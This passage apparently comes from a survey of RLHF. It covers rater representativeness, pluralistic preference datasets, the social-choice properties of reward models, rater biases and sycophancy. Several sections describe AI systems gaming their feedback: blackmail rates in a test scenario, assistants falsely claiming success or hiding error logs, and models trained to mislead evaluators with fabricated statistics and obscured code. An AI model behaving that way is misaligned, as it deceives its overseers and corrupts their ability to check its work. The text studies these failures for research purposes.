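*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that the best time to start depends on the goal. Starting after 20% to 60% of pretraining often made models most robust, while starting immediately made them easier to steer toward safe answers. The three studies used different texts and tests, so they don't settle the question.

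Later training can also weaken these effects. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) examined models from another project that had read alignment documents in midtraining, the stage between pretraining and SFT. In a test where an AI could commit blackmail, such a model did so 31.5% of the time after SFT, compared with 37% for a control model. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 32.5% and 45%. Adding the documents' effect directly to the finished model's parameters reduced blackmail to about 1% or less, but the researchers didn't test whether the reduction would survive further training.

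In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found an even more fragile effect in models of up to 110 billion parameters. Their midtraining documents described dispatchers of trading ships who followed a charter of rules instead of maximizing profit. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favored profit.

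Midtraining also generalized weakly to rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated, raising compliance with them from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another.

The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies. But the 2% result shows how hard such a change could be to notice, because the model that now usually chose profit retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before.

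## Whose preferences the reward represents

Pretraining gives a model leanings before any rater sees its answers. Human feedback then adds the preferences of particular people. The company training the model, its contractors and its users all influence whose preferences those are.

### Who decides what counts as a good answer

The company's preferences shape the reward before the raters' do, because the company chooses the prompts and writes the instructions. It can use those instructions to settle conflicts between values in advance. For example, OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first, so they had to judge a useful but risky answer by that rule, regardless of their own views.

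In its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic left more to its raters, mostly letting them interpret those two words "as they see fit". Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, object that such vague criteria can lead to inconsistent ratings and set no standard for what is acceptable. Precise instructions have a drawback too, since they replace the raters' judgment with the company's.

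The contractors who apply the instructions may not choose according to their own values. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that contractors have an incentive to give the ratings they expect their employers, who are mostly American or at least Western, to want. If a rater likes a blunt answer but assumes the client wants a polite one, the preference pair records a preference for politeness that neither may hold. Some raters also reportedly hand the work to a language model, whose choices enter the data as human ones.

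Users who click feedback buttons know what they wanted from the chatbot, while a contractor has to guess. But only some users click, and they don't share a standard for judging responses. The company also decides which clicks to use and how much to weight them.

The public knows little about who the raters are for current commercial models, but more about those for InstructGPT. InstructGPT's raters were mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65, according to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). Santurkar and colleagues also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the raters or data behind its commercial systems. In 2025, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues made a similar complaint about commercial models in general.

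Some companies publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These describe the intended result, but not who judged the answers or how those people handled cases the rules leave open.

### Which Americans the early models agreed with

Santurkar and colleagues measured how closely nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs matched American public opinion. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research polls and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

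Their measure takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that matches them perfectly scores 1. A model that always answers "a fair amount", one step away, scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

| Group | Base model (davinci) | Tuned model (text-davinci-003) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
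| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model's answers were closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes, while the tuned model's were closest to those of liberals and people with high incomes. But the gaps between groups are small, and the tuned model matched every group less well than the base model did. One likely reason is that the tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while real groups are divided. For example, its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. Strong optimization can cause this, as in the earlier example where a 70% majority became near certainty.

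The groups that OpenAI's tuned models matched best resemble InstructGPT's contractors. This suggests, but doesn't show, that the contractors caused the shift. Nobody outside OpenAI knew who had rated answers for the commercial models, and the base and tuned models may have differed in other ways. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models, and even OpenAI's liberal-leaning models matched conservatives on religion. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used models from 2022 and earlier and tested only multiple-choice answers.

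### Asking more people in more countries

Later projects collected preferences from more varied groups and recorded who held them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, including controversial ones, and rated the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what a good answer was.

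The ranking of models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven among people in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven among people in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, because even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. Topics also affected the rankings, but people disagreed about answers even to the same question, such as "Does God exist?"

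Kirk and colleagues drew groups of participants at random, let each group pick its favorite model, and measured how well that model suited others. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited people poorly. In the American sample, groups of 100 white participants chose models that suited the population as a whole well but suited non-white people less well. Even the most popular model had a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice when it appeared beside three others.

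PRISM has its own gaps. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that all of PRISM's participants spoke English, over 65% were white, and more than 40% came from the United States or Britain.

Recruiting different raters can't help much if all the answers they see express similar values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, raters can't express a preference for a religious one.

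The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. The answers differed along two dimensions from international values research: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus "survival" values (economic and physical security).

People's preferences varied widely in every country, but the 21 models tested gave a narrower range of answers, which covered the preferences of only 41% of people. In English, almost all the models' answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values. In Hindi, some models shifted toward traditional and survival values, so the language of a prompt can change which values appear.

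Four answers drawn independently from a model included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time. Asking the same model for "four responses that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Models trained toward a particular value on independently drawn answers beat the original model about half the time, no better than chance. Those trained on deliberately varied answers won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment tests whether models can learn a value from the data, not whether people like the outcome.

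Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by raters in the same five countries. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on them.

Agarwal and colleagues achieved wider coverage more cheaply by using an existing survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and had language models turn their answers into about 500,000 preference pairs, each with a prompt describing a realistic dilemma.

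| Data set | People | Countries | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, 2022 | 115 | Not stated | 169,352 comparisons |
| PRISM, 2024 | 1,500 | 75 | 27,172 user messages with rated answers |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | 3,603 | 5 | 233,319 comparisons |
| PLURAL, 2026 | 2,000 survey respondents | 20 | About 500,000 synthetic pairs |

Training a small Llama model on one country's PLURAL pairs moved its answers closer to that country's cultural profile, cutting the error by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. The profiles came from a separate survey of middle managers, who may not be typical of their countries. In a test with 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan, participants also chose the PLURAL models' answers more often when asked which answer was more typical of the country's values. They were not asked which answer they preferred.

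A model that represents a country's average well could still serve an unconventional person there badly. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested models on scenarios in which someone's wishes conflicted with a local norm. The models favored the person's wishes in 0.8% to 34.2% of cases, depending on the model family. Respondents in the PLURAL survey never saw the synthetic answers, so language models had to predict which answer each person would choose.

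### What reward models learn from the data

Even when the right people give the feedback, a reward model may learn something other than what they meant to teach. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined this using 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They compared two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one trained without these pairs and one with them.

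GPT-4 Turbo labeled each text for 19 features. Two were the intended values, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each feature changed the reward when the others stayed the same.

Before training on the value data, the reward model scored a harmless text 0.85 points lower than a harmful one, other things being equal. Afterward it scored the harmless text 2.09 points higher, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so good writing still raised the score.

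After training, the reward model still preferred the answer that the human had rejected in 26% of pairs. Revel and colleagues call this "alignment resistance", but much of it may be ordinary disagreement, since InstructGPT's raters disagreed with one another about as often. GPT-4 Turbo also found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. Where the reward model disagreed with the human both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human only 34% of the time. The human labels may be wrong in some of those cases, or the two models may share a standard of harmlessness that differs from the human's.

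Preference data can also leave a prejudice untouched because none of the comparisons involve it. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) studied bias against African Americans in Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They showed the model tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in standard American English, then measured which personality traits it associated with the writers. A difference in those traits reveals covert bias, since the prompt never mentions race. They measured overt bias by naming the racial group.

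The base model associated both very favorable and very unfavorable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. Three methods of preference training on Anthropic's data barely changed this pattern, though overt bias was easier to change. In a separate test using tweets with different meanings, nearly every model linked less prestigious jobs with African American English.

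An earlier abstract of *Aligning to What?* was more negative, reporting that in most cases preference training made both kinds of bias worse or left them about the same. The full paper reports "only marginal changes", which is the safer summary. Barnhart and colleagues used a form of fine-tuning that adjusts few parameters, and they acknowledge that harmlessness data was never certain to fix covert bias.

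### One score for people who disagree

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often raters prefer the answer in each row to the one in each column.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Answer A beats both B and C in head-to-head majority votes, but a Bradley-Terry reward model trained equally on all three pairs gives B the highest score, about 0.3 above A. The model predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A, when only 40% do. If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 chooses B about 95% of the time.

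This happens because minimizing the loss makes each answer's average predicted win rate equal its average actual win rate. A higher score raises an answer's predicted chance of beating each rival, so the answer with the highest average win rate in the table must get the highest score.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this holds in general when every answer can have its own score and comparisons are unlimited. Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it. With 100 voters, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40.

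The result connects RLHF to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. A is a Condorcet winner here, meaning an option that beats every other one head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists a tendency to pass over Condorcet winners among the Borda count's known failures.

Choosing B isn't obviously wrong, though, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the Borda count favors widely acceptable answers over those that a narrower majority supports. Critics usually complain that this rewards bland answers.

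The influence of C, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. Without C, A would beat B 60 to 40. In RLHF, a language model usually writes the candidates, so the winner can depend on which other answers it happened to produce. Models also tend to write many paraphrases of the same answer, and each one counts as a separate candidate. Halpern and colleagues describe a proposed fix that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but a developer still has to decide what counts as a near-duplicate.

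The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 40% and A would win.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college. Each user reported their preference correctly, but the reward model had no information about who was answering or what was at stake for them.

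Real training departs from the theorem in ways that can help or hurt. Usually only one rater labels each pair, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects pairwise majorities under that assumption, though how reassuring this is depends on who the rater is. But a real reward model must also score every answer with the same parameters, and Halpern and colleagues review a proof that a simple model of this kind can misrank two answers even when every rater agrees on their order.

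Developers can choose a different voting rule. If they take the majority vote on each pair before training, A wins. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows how to design training losses that correspond to other classical rules. Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score and looks for a policy that no other policy can beat in a majority of comparisons. In the example, that policy would always choose A. When preferences form a cycle, it would choose among several answers at random. But always choosing A gives 40% of people their least favorite answer, so these methods don't avoid the value judgment.

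### What developers could do about disagreement

The simplest policy is to give everyone the same default behavior and publish the rules behind it. People can then criticize the rules and notice when a model breaks them. Some default is unavoidable because, as Santurkar and colleagues point out, any response to a contested question takes a position, even a refusal.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that a single default imposes the values of powerful groups on everyone else. A few companies, mostly American, choose those values, and people elsewhere get the message that their own values and ways of speaking matter less. The values are also fixed at the time of training, though people's views change. Even if the companies publish their rules, they are still imposing these values on others.

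A defender of defaults could reply that leaving out human feedback would not make a model neutral, since its pretraining text also favors some groups. A company could also limit its firm rules to matters on which people broadly agree. PRISM's participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little disagreement. Their ratings of whether a model should reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied widely. Such a limit works for facts and courtesy but gives little guidance on abortion or religion, where the objection is strongest.

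Personalization avoids much of the need for compromise. If even the most popular model in PRISM is the first choice of fewer than half of people, different users could reasonably get different models. But Kirk and colleagues note that a person's preferences can conflict with their own interests or other people's, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that personalization could create echo chambers and increase polarization. A company could let users adjust the model within limits, but it would still have to set those limits. It would also need enough data on each user. Community Alignment has a median of 26 conversations per rater, compared with 6 in PRISM.

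A third approach keeps the disagreement visible in the reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer, so developers can use a wide range as a sign that people are judging the answer by different standards. They tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the reward model labels for which standard each rater had used.

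An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of jailbreak prompts. One version of the new model did so on 32% when the researchers used its average score, but on only 13% when they used a score near the bottom of its range. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Using the low score works well when it reflects real danger, but on a question of taste or politics it could let a small minority block answers that most people want.

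A related idea is a jury-style reward, in which a model predicts how a chosen panel would vote. Developers can give more seats to a minority that a question affects most, such as low-income students in the Pell Grant case. Whoever picks the jury then has much of the power the company had before.

Public input would give that power to a wider group. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that social choice theory can help decide who takes part, what they are asked and how to combine their answers. Anthropic tried a version of this in 2023, when it asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants can argue about a rule directly, instead of having a reward model infer one from their choices. But a company can still choose the participants and ignore the result, and voters can still outvote the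 people a rule affects most.

Better representation alone would not satisfy Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, who argue that many harms arise from where and how people use a system, which raters can't assess from isolated examples. They want safety work to cover institutions as well as models. They accept that feedback has improved language models, so their argument is compatible with collecting it more fairly. But it is a reason not to treat a high reward as proof that a model is safe or ethical, even if the reward is based on a perfectly representative sample.

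## What raters misjudge and what they cannot see

Even raters who represent everyone fairly and agree on what makes an answer good can choose the worse of two answers. Sometimes they have the evidence but weigh it badly, as when a confident tone distracts them from an error they could have found by checking. In other cases they lack the evidence. If a chatbot reports that it has backed up a folder, a rater who sees only the report can't tell whether the backup exists.

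Some cases fall in between, because the evidence is there but people can't use it well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

### Confident answers and their errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people notice. They instructed chatbots to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked raters, who did not see these instructions, to mark factual errors and to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the chatbot refused the request.

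| Tone the chatbot was told to use | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, but raters found the fewest errors in them. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks are not a perfect standard, but the gap between the errors they found and the errors raters found is large even for answers with no instruction about tone.

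Preference data usually records only which answer a rater preferred overall, which can make errors even harder to detect. In a separate experiment, one group of raters marked errors in 900 answers while another scored their overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to rate a wrong answer above a refusal to answer a reasonable request.

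First impressions also seem to matter. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters answers that a model had written for a different prompt. The raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores. This doesn't prove that tone caused the high scores, since good answers may also sound more assured. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. The models differed in many other ways, so the researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness.

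### Length, lists and jargon

Raters in the same study preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. It is hard to say how much of this preference is a mistake, because longer answers often contain more useful information.

To find out, researchers can change the style of an answer and keep its content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, vaguer, more like a list, fuller of jargon or more agreeable to the user. In one example, a phrase about healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair of answers, with 100 pairs for each of the five features. The researchers compared the majority's choices with the scores of four public reward models.

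For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Across all five features, the presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the reward models favored features that people slightly disliked.

This may have come from the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one of the two answers used jargon, raters preferred it 54.4% of the time. Perhaps knowledgeable answers tend to use more technical terms. If so, the raters may have chosen well, and the reward model may have learned to reward the terms themselves, much as the formal tone spread in the earlier example.

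When only one answer had a list, people preferred it 65.5% of the time. They also liked lists in the controlled pairs, where the reward models mostly agreed with them. People may like text that is easy to scan, or they may mistake tidy formatting for careful thought. We can't tell which from their choices alone.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature, such as added jargon. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the first RewardBench hardly changed. But disagreement about lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the training had weakened a preference that people shared.

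### Familiar wording and the loss of variety

People also tend to prefer familiar wording. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for this preference in HelpSteer, a public data set with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and measured how typical each answer was by the probability a base model gave it. The more typical answers received higher helpfulness ratings.

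The researchers describe the reward as the answer's true quality plus a bonus for being typical:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Substituting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

The exponent is greater than 1 whenever α is positive, so answers that were already likely gain at the expense of the rest. Suppose a model knows three equally good jokes about coffee, and α is 0.5:

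| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| β = 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| β = 0.1 | 95.2% | 4.4% | 0.4% |

The example shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a real model. The estimates of α use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so the two are on different scales.

A rater who picks the more familiar of two jokes hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The harm appears only when the model gives nearly everyone the same joke, and a rater comparing two answers cannot see that repetition.

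Models can still produce the other jokes, however. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses along with their probabilities, creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as usual. This recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. The probabilities may be unnecessary, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking only for many answers worked about as well.

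Raters' taste is only one possible cause of repetitive output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research that traced an overused story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data.

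### Tired or distressed raters

The same rater may judge differently at the end of a long shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under lasting stress come to favor answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could change in the same direction.

The paper has no data showing that this happens. It presents a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, which would test only whether its measures of emotional tone are reliable. The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for comforting answers grows as the rater sees more distressing material. Testing it would require records that companies don't publish.

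Other kinds of labeling provide some indirect evidence. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled the sentiment of texts. Over seven batches, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9, which may mean they were paying less attention. The trend was clear for two people and weaker for the third.

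*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who sorted images into ten categories. They were 94.9% accurate on average, but one of them was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. The researchers picked this person as an example of an abrupt decline, so the case doesn't show how common such declines are. The two studies make it plausible that fatigue affects RLHF data, but neither involved preference pairs, and the size of any effect is unknown.

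### When the evidence never reaches the rater

In a 2017 experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. Raters saw only a flat image of the three-dimensional scene. As Casper and colleagues describe it, the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of toward the object, which looked like a grasp to the raters. They couldn't have caught the error by looking more carefully, because the image didn't show depth.

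Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed this kind of problem mathematically. In their model, the rater sees an observation O(s) of what really happened, s, and forms a belief B about the possibilities. The rater then judges the behavior by its expected value under that belief:

apparent value of s = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over every possible s′

G is the true value to the rater. If raters choose according to apparent value, RLHF with unlimited comparisons will favor the policy with the highest apparent value, which may not have the highest G.

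Suppose an assistant succeeds at its task 60% of the time. The rater sees only the assistant's report and gives a reward of 1 if the assistant claims success and 0 if it admits failure.

| How the assistant reports | Tasks that succeed | Reports that claim success | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Always claims success | 60% | 100% | 1 |

The second assistant does no better work and is less useful, because its reports contain no information, but it earns more.

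Training can strengthen this habit even if it starts out rare. Suppose the reference model falsely claims success after 5% of its failures. The ideal policy then does so after 28% of failures at β = 0.5, 74% at β = 0.25 and 99.9% at β = 0.1.

A more skeptical rater doesn't solve the problem, because the reward still depends only on the report. The same report therefore scores best whether or not the task succeeded. If the rater gives every claim of success only 0.6, claiming success is still better than admitting failure, which earns 0. If the rater rewards admissions more than claims, the assistant does best by always reporting failure.

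Checking some of the results can make a false claim earn less than an honest admission. Suppose the rater checks a quarter of the claims and gives −4 for each false one it finds. A false claim then earns 0.75 · 1 − 0.25 · 4 = −0.25 on average. This works only if the rater can find out what happened at a cost the developer can afford.

The policy that looks best to raters may have less true value than the best policy. Lang and colleagues prove that when this happens, and what raters observe is fully determined by what occurred, the policy that looks best must have at least one of two faults compared with the best policy. Either it makes raters overestimate its results more, which the researchers call deceptive inflation, or it sacrifices real value to keep raters from underestimating it, which the researchers call overjustification.

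They illustrate both with an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log the rater reads. If the rater assumes that a log without errors means nothing went wrong, the assistant gets a higher rating for hiding a failed installation than for showing it. If the rater is too suspicious of a short log, the assistant gets a higher rating for printing pages of detail that the rater doesn't want to read. Both can happen without the assistant intending anything, because training reinforces whatever looks better to the rater.

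### Evaluators with three minutes to decide

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how RLHF affects people's ability to spot wrong answers. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and old by today's standards.

One model answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. The other model wrote programs. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

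The researchers trained the question-answering model in two runs, one with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, imitating how people in a pilot study had checked code.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
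|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After RLHF, the models' accuracy barely improved, but people approved their answers more often. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. The figures for wrong answers cover the same questions before and after RLHF, because they count only those the model got wrong both times.

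The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so their errors weren't simply due to less effort. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, depending on the task and reward, so the result didn't depend on a few gullible people.

The models had become better at making wrong answers look right. The question-answering model gave more consistent arguments and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to find.

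When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The evaluators in the experiment both misjudged evidence and missed some of it. They had the passage, but few people can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. Casper and colleagues note that too little time or attention can have the same effect as hiding part of the evidence. Wen and colleagues did not test longer time limits or more skilled evaluators, so their figures don't apply directly to specialists who spend an hour on an answer.

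### Why more ratings do not fix shared errors

Averaging more ratings removes random errors, but not an error that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the measured preference as

p = p₀ + f · δ

where p₀ is the preference without the error, f is the share of judgments it affects, and δ is how far it shifts them. If it affects 20% of judgments and shifts them by 15 points, a true 50% becomes 53%. Ten thousand ratings would typically measure that 53% to within about half a point, and it would look like a real preference.

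Optimization can amplify such a small shift. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 53% preference rate corresponds to a reward difference of 0.12. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 gives the favored one 77% of the time. The figures for f and δ are illustrative, but the calculation applies to any error that raters share, such as overrating confident answers.

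### Telling values from errors

To correct a bias, a developer has to know which choices were errors. Hosking and colleagues had to check the facts to identify errors, because the choices alone were not enough.

Suppose raters choose a confident answer over a cautious one 70% of the time, so the log-odds are 0.85. Suppose also that the log-odds are the sum of how much more the raters value the confident answer and how far an error pushes them toward it. Many combinations fit:

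| What the raters want | Difference in value | Effect of error | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence for its own sake | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy, which is equal in both answers | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Caution, but they misread confidence as competence | −1 | 1.85 | 0.85 |

The preference data is identical in the first and third cases, even though the model should sound confident in the first and cautious in the third. More comparisons would give a more precise estimate of the 0.85 but would not separate its two parts.

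*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that the same behavior is compatible with many combinations of what people want and how they make mistakes, and that choosing the simplest combination doesn't reliably find the true one. Finding it requires further assumptions, such as that people judge better when they have more time.

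A rater may not have a settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some choices reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak ones that depend on the context, and some reflect none at all.

Knowing what raters believe about the things they can't see helps, but not always enough. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which the developer knew those beliefs exactly and corrected for them. Training with the correction found the best policy in three of the four, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. In the remaining case, the rater's choices fitted more than one set of values, because a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages. The developer could not learn how much the rater minded the suppression, even from unlimited choices.

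*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows when intervention can separate a user's biases from their preferences. In its model, the user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and learns from the results. An observer sees the choices but not the results.

If the user's bias is fixed, the observer can't detect it, no matter how long they watch. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, but the user mistakes a third of its failures for successes. The user perceives a success rate of 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 60%, and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 60% of the time.

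Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. A user who is confident in an option dismisses its failures and may keep choosing it. The observer can test for this bias by making the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will eventually give up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias will probably continue. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the user starts out confident enough, a finite number of forced failures can distinguish these two kinds of user with any desired reliability. The same test can fail for a fixed bias. It is still unknown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

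The proof concerns a simplified model of learning rather than people comparing chatbot answers, but developers could intervene in a similar way. They could show raters a confident answer, record their choice, and then show them a fact-check. If raters change their minds, their first choice was a mistake by their own standards. If they don't, they may value the confident style, or they may be dismissing the correction. The test also requires someone to produce the missing evidence, such as whether the assistant that succeeds 60% of the time completed the task.

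## Sycophancy, traced from rater to product

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Researchers have traced it from raters' choices through reward models and training to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. Because users are often right, agreement is sycophantic only when the model endorses something it should have questioned.

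### Early evidence

In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested whether language models match the opinions users say they hold, for example on politics or philosophy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

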